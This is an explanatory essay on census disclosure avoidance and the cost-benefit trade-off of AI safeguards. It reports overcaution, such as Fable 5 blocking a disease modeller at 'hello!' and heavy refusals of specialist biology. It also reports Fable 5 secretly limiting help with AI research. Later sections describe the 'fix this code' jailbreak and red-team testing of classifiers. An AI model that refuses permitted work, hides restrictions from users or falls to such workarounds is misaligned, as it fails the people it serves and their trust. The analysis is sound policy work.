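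### The 2026 ban on noise

Opponents continued to object after the 2020 data came out. In 2025 Republican groups in Florida sued over the noise, and Senator Jim Banks called for an investigation into the accuracy of the 2020 census. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from all new statistical products. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes accurate and objective information a primary goal. Under the order, the Bureau is to prefer coarsening (rounding or grouping figures) and withhold figures only as a last resort.

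The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping as a form of noise, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method either. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It calls the order a positive shift but warns that coarsening and withholding can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

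Someone who needs certainty might prefer a coarse figure to a noisy one, because a statement that a block has 10 to 19 residents is true, while a noisy count of 14 may be false. But the Bureau was already free to publish ranges wherever they worked better. Taking away its option to add noise cannot improve the best combination of accuracy and privacy it can achieve, and will make that combination worse wherever noise was the better choice.

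Someone can also uncover secrets by combining coarse figures. Dwork and colleagues, who want the order reversed, give the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with a brewery and a bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose the Bureau publishes only the following invented totals, each covering two businesses.

| Group | Employees |
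|---|---|
| Both North Bend businesses | 42 |
| Both South Bend businesses | 27 |
| Both breweries | 48 |
| Both bottlers | 21 |
| Both publicly owned businesses | 39 |

The four businesses have 42 + 27 = 69 employees, so the two that are not publicly owned have 69 − 39 = 30. The totals for North Bend and for breweries add up to 90. That sum counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of the two businesses that are not publicly owned once. Subtracting their 30 employees leaves 60, which is twice the number at the North Bend brewery, so the brewery has exactly 30 employees. Attackers can combine partial answers from an AI system in the same way.

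Withholding figures would be safer only if the Bureau withheld many of them. Abowd and colleagues calculated that the rules from the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables in 2010, and mapmakers need those tables to draw districts. Even then, the rules would not have provably protected against reconstruction, because the Bureau would still have published other figures that someone could use to work out the missing ones.

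The order does not change the law on confidentiality, so the Bureau must still protect people's answers, using the methods the order still allows. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU), in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), expects less privacy, less usable data or both. It also reports that the order has indefinitely delayed the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households. The Bureau says it will gradually move that survey to permitted methods, finishing by 2029. Bureau leaders said at a conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products, according to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). Those products could still contain fewer figures for small towns.

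Dwork and colleagues attribute the ban to politics. They quote a conservative group's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship from census data, though the law already forbids the Bureau to reveal an individual's citizenship. Whatever the motive, the Department's decision was a matter of policy that mathematics could not settle. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* warns of two opposite mistakes: hiding a policy choice inside technical work and demanding more from a method than it can deliver. Setting ε at 19.61 came close to the first, since few people outside the field could tell what the number meant. Asking for exact, detailed and confidential tables without noise risks the second.

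### How far does the comparison with AI go?

AI companies that set a leakage cap would face the same kinds of disagreement. The theorems behind differential privacy did not change between 2019 and 2026, but the Bureau more than quadrupled ε and the Department then banned the method. A proof that more safety means less usefulness would leave an AI company just as free to choose its cap. The company would also have to decide what an attacker could have learned without its system, as the Bureau had to separate breaches from good guesses. And the average loss of usefulness could be small even if a few users, such as incident responders, lost a lot, just as accurate state totals do not guarantee an accurate count for Monowi.

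The Bureau had an easier task than an AI company does, partly because it is the only publisher of a complete count for every block. An attacker who finds its tables too noisy has no close substitute, whereas one refused by an AI company may simply switch to an open-weight model.

The Bureau also publishes a fixed set of tables, so it can attack them with its own software and add more noise before releasing them. It knows how many statistics there will be, so it can divide a total ε among them. An AI developer cannot list its system's answers in advance or be sure who will combine them. However, the developer can tighten its policy later, which the Bureau cannot do for tables it has already published, such as those from 2010.

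Finally, the law requires the Bureau to protect the answers of each person and business. The law does not fully settle what counts as identifying someone, but the Bureau can check an attack's results against the true answers in its own files. AI companies have no equally specific legal duty to keep particular knowledge from the public, and no complete list of the dangerous facts their systems should not reveal.

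## Who should bear the cost, and how much is acceptable?

Without a specific legal duty to follow, an AI company has to weigh what an answer is worth to benign users against the harm an attacker might do with it. Suppose a system receives many requests of the same kind and cannot tell which ones come from attackers. The choice then depends on four quantities:

- π is the attackers' share of the requests.
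- v is the value of an answer to a benign user.
- u is how much an answer raises the chance that an attacker causes serious harm.
- H is the size of that harm in dollars.

If the attacker's own benefit counts for nothing, the company should answer when:

(1 − π)v > πuH

The left side is the average benefit of answering a request, and the right side is the average harm.

Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker who could do $1 billion of harm. If u is 0.0001, answering a million requests causes $100,000 of harm on average, so an answer must be worth about $0.10 to each benign user to offset that harm. The table also shows the result for a harm of $100 billion.

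| Added chance of harm (u) | Answer must be worth, if H is $1 billion | Answer must be worth, if H is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $0.10 | $10 |
| 0.001 | $1 | $100 |
| 0.01 | $10 | $1,000 |

u and v depend on what people could get elsewhere. If a free model already gives the attacker the same help, u is zero. When Fable 5 passes a request to Opus 4.8, the benign user loses only the difference in usefulness between the two models' answers.

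A tenfold increase in the number of attackers would raise the required value as much as a tenfold increase in u or H. But people who argue publicly about safeguards say little about π, perhaps because only the companies see the traffic and attackers try to blend in. They mostly disagree about whether an answer gives attackers anything new, how bad an attack could be, and how much defenders and scientists need the answer. Two people who differ only over whether u is 0.0001 or 0.01 will disagree about whether the AI should give an answer worth between 10 cents and $10.

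A company can go wrong by applying the rule to one answer at a time. Suppose an attack needs 20 answers. Having all 20 adds 1% to the attacker's chance of causing the harm, and having only 19 adds nothing. The first 19 answers each have a u of zero, so the company would give them all. It may not know who is asking for the twentieth.

Comparing whole policies works better. If an attacker sends 20 of 20 million requests and causes $10 million of harm on average, that is $0.50 of harm per request, so answering everything makes sense only if the average answer is worth more than $0.50. But the company needs to withhold only one of the 20 answers, as in Sun and colleagues' model. If 1% of requests are for that answer, withholding it means refusing 200,000 requests to prevent $10 million of harm, which is justified if the answer is worth less than $50 to each person refused.

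### How a low average can hide a high cost

Companies usually report false refusals as a share of all traffic. Suppose benign specialist biology requests make up 0.5% of a system's traffic, and its safeguards block half of them and nothing else. The overall false-refusal rate is then 0.25%, even though biologists making these requests get answers only half the time. The overall rate can therefore be very low even when refusal rates on specialist biology tasks are as high as researchers have measured.

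When Fable 5 launched, under 5% of sessions triggered its safeguards, even though Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. But according to the news report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, the safeguards switched Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, to Opus 4.8 at the start of essentially every session. In one of those sessions, the only message was "hello!".

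The block rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a system blocks 0.25% of requests at random, about 4.9% of 20-request sessions will contain at least one block, so the same safeguards can look many times worse when measured per session.

Anthropic has published much lower rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.05% of a month's traffic for a newer system. These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas Fable 5's also covered cybersecurity and most ordinary biology, so the difference in rates does not show that Anthropic's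 classifiers became less accurate.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. An intermediate design refused 0.036%, less than the final system. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the intermediate design in 569,000 attempts and one in the final system in 198,000. At the intermediate design's rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so these counts are weak evidence that the final system's extra refusals improved protection.

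Researchers who design safeguards often set a cap on false refusals in advance. The table shows how much specialist biology a system could block under each cap, if biology makes up 0.5% of traffic and every refusal falls on it.

| Rate | How researchers arrived at it | Most specialist biology the system could block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Measured for the first Constitutional Classifiers | 76% |
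| 0.05% | Measured by Cunningham and colleagues | 10% |
| 0.1% | Chosen by Cunningham and colleagues, for a public collection of conversations | 20% |
| 0.5% | Chosen by Sun and colleagues, for unrelated requests | 100% |

These are upper limits, but they matter in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found that the part of their system that monitors the model's internal activity flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. Sun and colleagues partly avoided the problem by setting an additional 1% cap for benign requests that matched an attacker's.

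Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) also aimed for 1% in *BioFirewall*, which describes software that screens plans for editing human genomes. Their test classifier got no closer than 1.105%, and at that setting it caught 72% of the stand-ins for toxins, with an uncertainty range of 43% to 89%. Under the decision rule, the right share depends on what the refused answers are worth and how much harm the refusals prevent, so the rule does not single out 1% or any other round number.

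A test with no refusals can still leave the true refusal rate uncertain. The complete BioFirewall system refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If its true refusal rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)²⁸⁸, which falls to 5% when f is 1.03%. But the plans came from only three templates. If plans from the same template always get the same decision, the test had only three independent results, and by the same calculation f could be as high as 63.2%.

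### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

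The order came after the Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the model refused to review flawed code for security problems but would repair the same code. A repair reveals where the flaw was, so an attacker could use the method to find weaknesses in other people's software.

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review the report. She concluded that repairing code and testing the repair is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and that this value outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories conceded that Anthropic's strongest models were good at exploiting flaws but argued that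 other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work.

In terms of the rule, the experts argued that u was small and v was large. They had some evidence for the second point. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws that it fixed in one version of the Firefox browser. But Mozilla was a known defender using a restricted model, so this is better evidence for the value of verified access than for the value of opening Fable 5 to everyone.

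Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model the company tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, u was close to zero for this technique, and blocking it could hinder attackers very little.

The government had a broader reason for the order, which iTnews reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A foreign intelligence service might get far more from these models than the Amazon researchers did, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a general way around the safeguards. Weaker models' success at one task therefore cannot settle whether the order was justified. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that officials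 gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and outsiders have seen little more evidence than that.

Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the government had really wanted to stop everyone from using the models. He compared the order to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which the Clinton administration later loosened. He warned that cutting off allies would endanger the United States, because attackers can enter American systems through a weaker partner abroad.

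On 26 June the government let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

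Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the fix, since Anthropic's new classifier nearly always blocks the technique, but right that the model would become less useful, since the classifier also causes false refusals. If weaker models can do the same work, Anthropic gave up some usefulness for very little security, although the change helped get the model back online.

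### How much does AI add to an attacker's chances?

The most direct evidence on u in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to choose their own materials.

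Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this gap fell just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

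So few people completed the core sequence that the trial could not rule out a meaningful benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, this is a rise of about 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 2-point fall to a 9-point rise.

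These figures give a rough value for u. Participants sent about 23 prompts a day over 39 sessions, or roughly 900 each. A 9-point rise spread over 900 answers is about 0.0001 per answer, which gives a required value of $0.10 with the earlier figures for π and H. The best estimate gives about $0.02. Both values assume that everyone who completes the tasks goes on to cause $1 billion of harm. This greatly exaggerates the danger, since an attacker would still have to obtain, produce and use something harmful.

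The estimate may be too low in other ways. Participants were novices, while Anthropic also worries about well-resourced groups that already have skilled staff and laboratories. The models date from mid-2025 and often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Newer models may make fewer of these errors. The average also treats all 900 answers as equally useful, although a few may have provided most of the help.

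Newer but less direct evidence suggests that u has risen. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It based this on its own capability assessments and gave no figure for the rule. Ali and colleagues describe a 2026 test in which AI agents beat the median expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments. A laboratory robot then followed a model's written instructions and assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Robots like this could make manual skill less of a barrier for attackers.

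### When to restrict, and who decides

Anthropic started with strict rules for biology and loosened them in its August update. The best argument for starting strict is that a company can reverse a refusal but cannot take back an answer. If u is uncertain, a company can assume a high value at first and lower it as evidence comes in. But people with everyday health and biology questions got weaker answers for about two months, professional biologists still got weaker answers after the update, and Anthropic had no obligation to loosen its rules. Access also remained unequal in September, when Axios reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone while Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

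Others would allow access by default and deal with misuse when it happens. Moussouris comes closest to this position, though her argument was about the value of access rather than how to punish attackers. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made the related point to Scientific American that governments lose control of what they ban because people find other ways to get it. Access by default makes most sense when companies can detect misuse quickly and the harm can be repaired. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to detect misuse. But the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, and punishing someone who has released a dangerous virus does not contain the virus.

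A third approach is to restrict only what adds to existing sources, as the open letter suggested. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would apply a similar idea to jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

- takes the user further beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models
- works for more kinds of attack
- needs less effort to turn into a real attack
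- is easier for others to find.

The first and third criteria correspond roughly to u. The second affects how much harm is possible, and the fourth affects how many attackers will use the method.

Total risk can grow if each model is compared only with existing tools. Suppose two companies each have a model that would raise an intruder's chance of success from 25% to 85%. Once both models are public, each company can correctly say that restricting its own would achieve nothing, because the intruder could use the other. Yet together the two models have raised the intruder's chance of success by 60 percentage points. Preventing this would require restricting both models, which is a reason to involve governments.

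Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In practice, officials negotiated case by case. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that on the day officials cleared Mythos 5 for selected companies, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Stamos told Axios that the Fable 5 order set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research.

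A government can use secret intelligence about attackers and represent the people an attack would hurt, and a company can't easily do either. But officials may be no better at estimating u, and politics can influence them. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed official complained that Anthropic had hired a "radical Democrat" (Moussouris) to review the Amazon findings. Her politics have no bearing on whether a weaker model can find the same flaws.

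### Objections to the rule

The rule depends on the average value of H, which a few catastrophes can dominate. Suppose 99% of successful attacks cause $1 billion of harm and 1% cause $1 trillion. The average is then about $11 billion, and more than 90% of it comes from the rare catastrophes. With a u of 0.0001, an answer would have to be worth $1.10, instead of the $0.10 required if every successful attack caused $1 billion of harm. If only one attack in a thousand were catastrophic, the answer would have to be worth about $0.20. Nobody has enough data on catastrophic attacks to choose between these estimates.

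Some people would refuse to assign a finite value to the harm of a catastrophe that kills millions. But if H is infinite, the rule forbids every answer that helps an attacker at all, including much of basic biology. A leakage cap can limit the danger without assigning it a value, though someone still has to decide how tight the cap should be. Extreme benefits count too. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, and a refusal might occasionally delay an important treatment.

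Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar difficulty for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Several AI companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. They acted before the laboratory trial had measured u, and the trial's best estimate was small.

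Another objection is that the rule ignores how losses are distributed. It treats a loss of $10 for each of a million people the same as a loss of $10 million for one hospital. It also measures value in money, which favours a wealthy security company over a clinic in a poor country that needs the answer just as much. The order against Fable 5 singled out foreigners, although Swire's argument suggests that protecting foreigners' systems also protects Americans.

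A related problem is that an average can hide the few users who need an answer most. Suppose the company should give an answer only if it is worth at least $10 to the average benign user. Of every 1,000 benign users, 990 value it at $1 and the other 10 value it at $401. The average is $5, so the company should refuse them all if it cannot tell them apart. If it can verify the 10 who need the answer most, it can serve them and recover about 80% of the lost value. Users who go through verification help make everyone safer, so there is a good case for the company to pay for the checks and make them quick.

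The company's interests also differ from those in the rule. It earns only part of what an answer is worth to a user and might bear only part of the damage from an attack. It may refuse too much or too little, depending on whether its earnings or its share of the damage influences it more. Bad publicity from one attack could make it refuse far more than the rule justifies, while competition for customers could make it refuse less than the rule requires.

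Fable 5 gave people a reason to distrust companies that set these terms alone. At launch, it secretly limited help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). The restriction was negligible for most users, but it fell on AI researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic's competitors. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and agreed to tell users when the restriction applied.

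In an explanation reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false refusals. The company warned that visible limits might block more harmless requests for a while. Those refusals would hinder researchers, but researchers who see a refusal can complain or use another model. If the system quietly gives them worse help, they may blame their own work.
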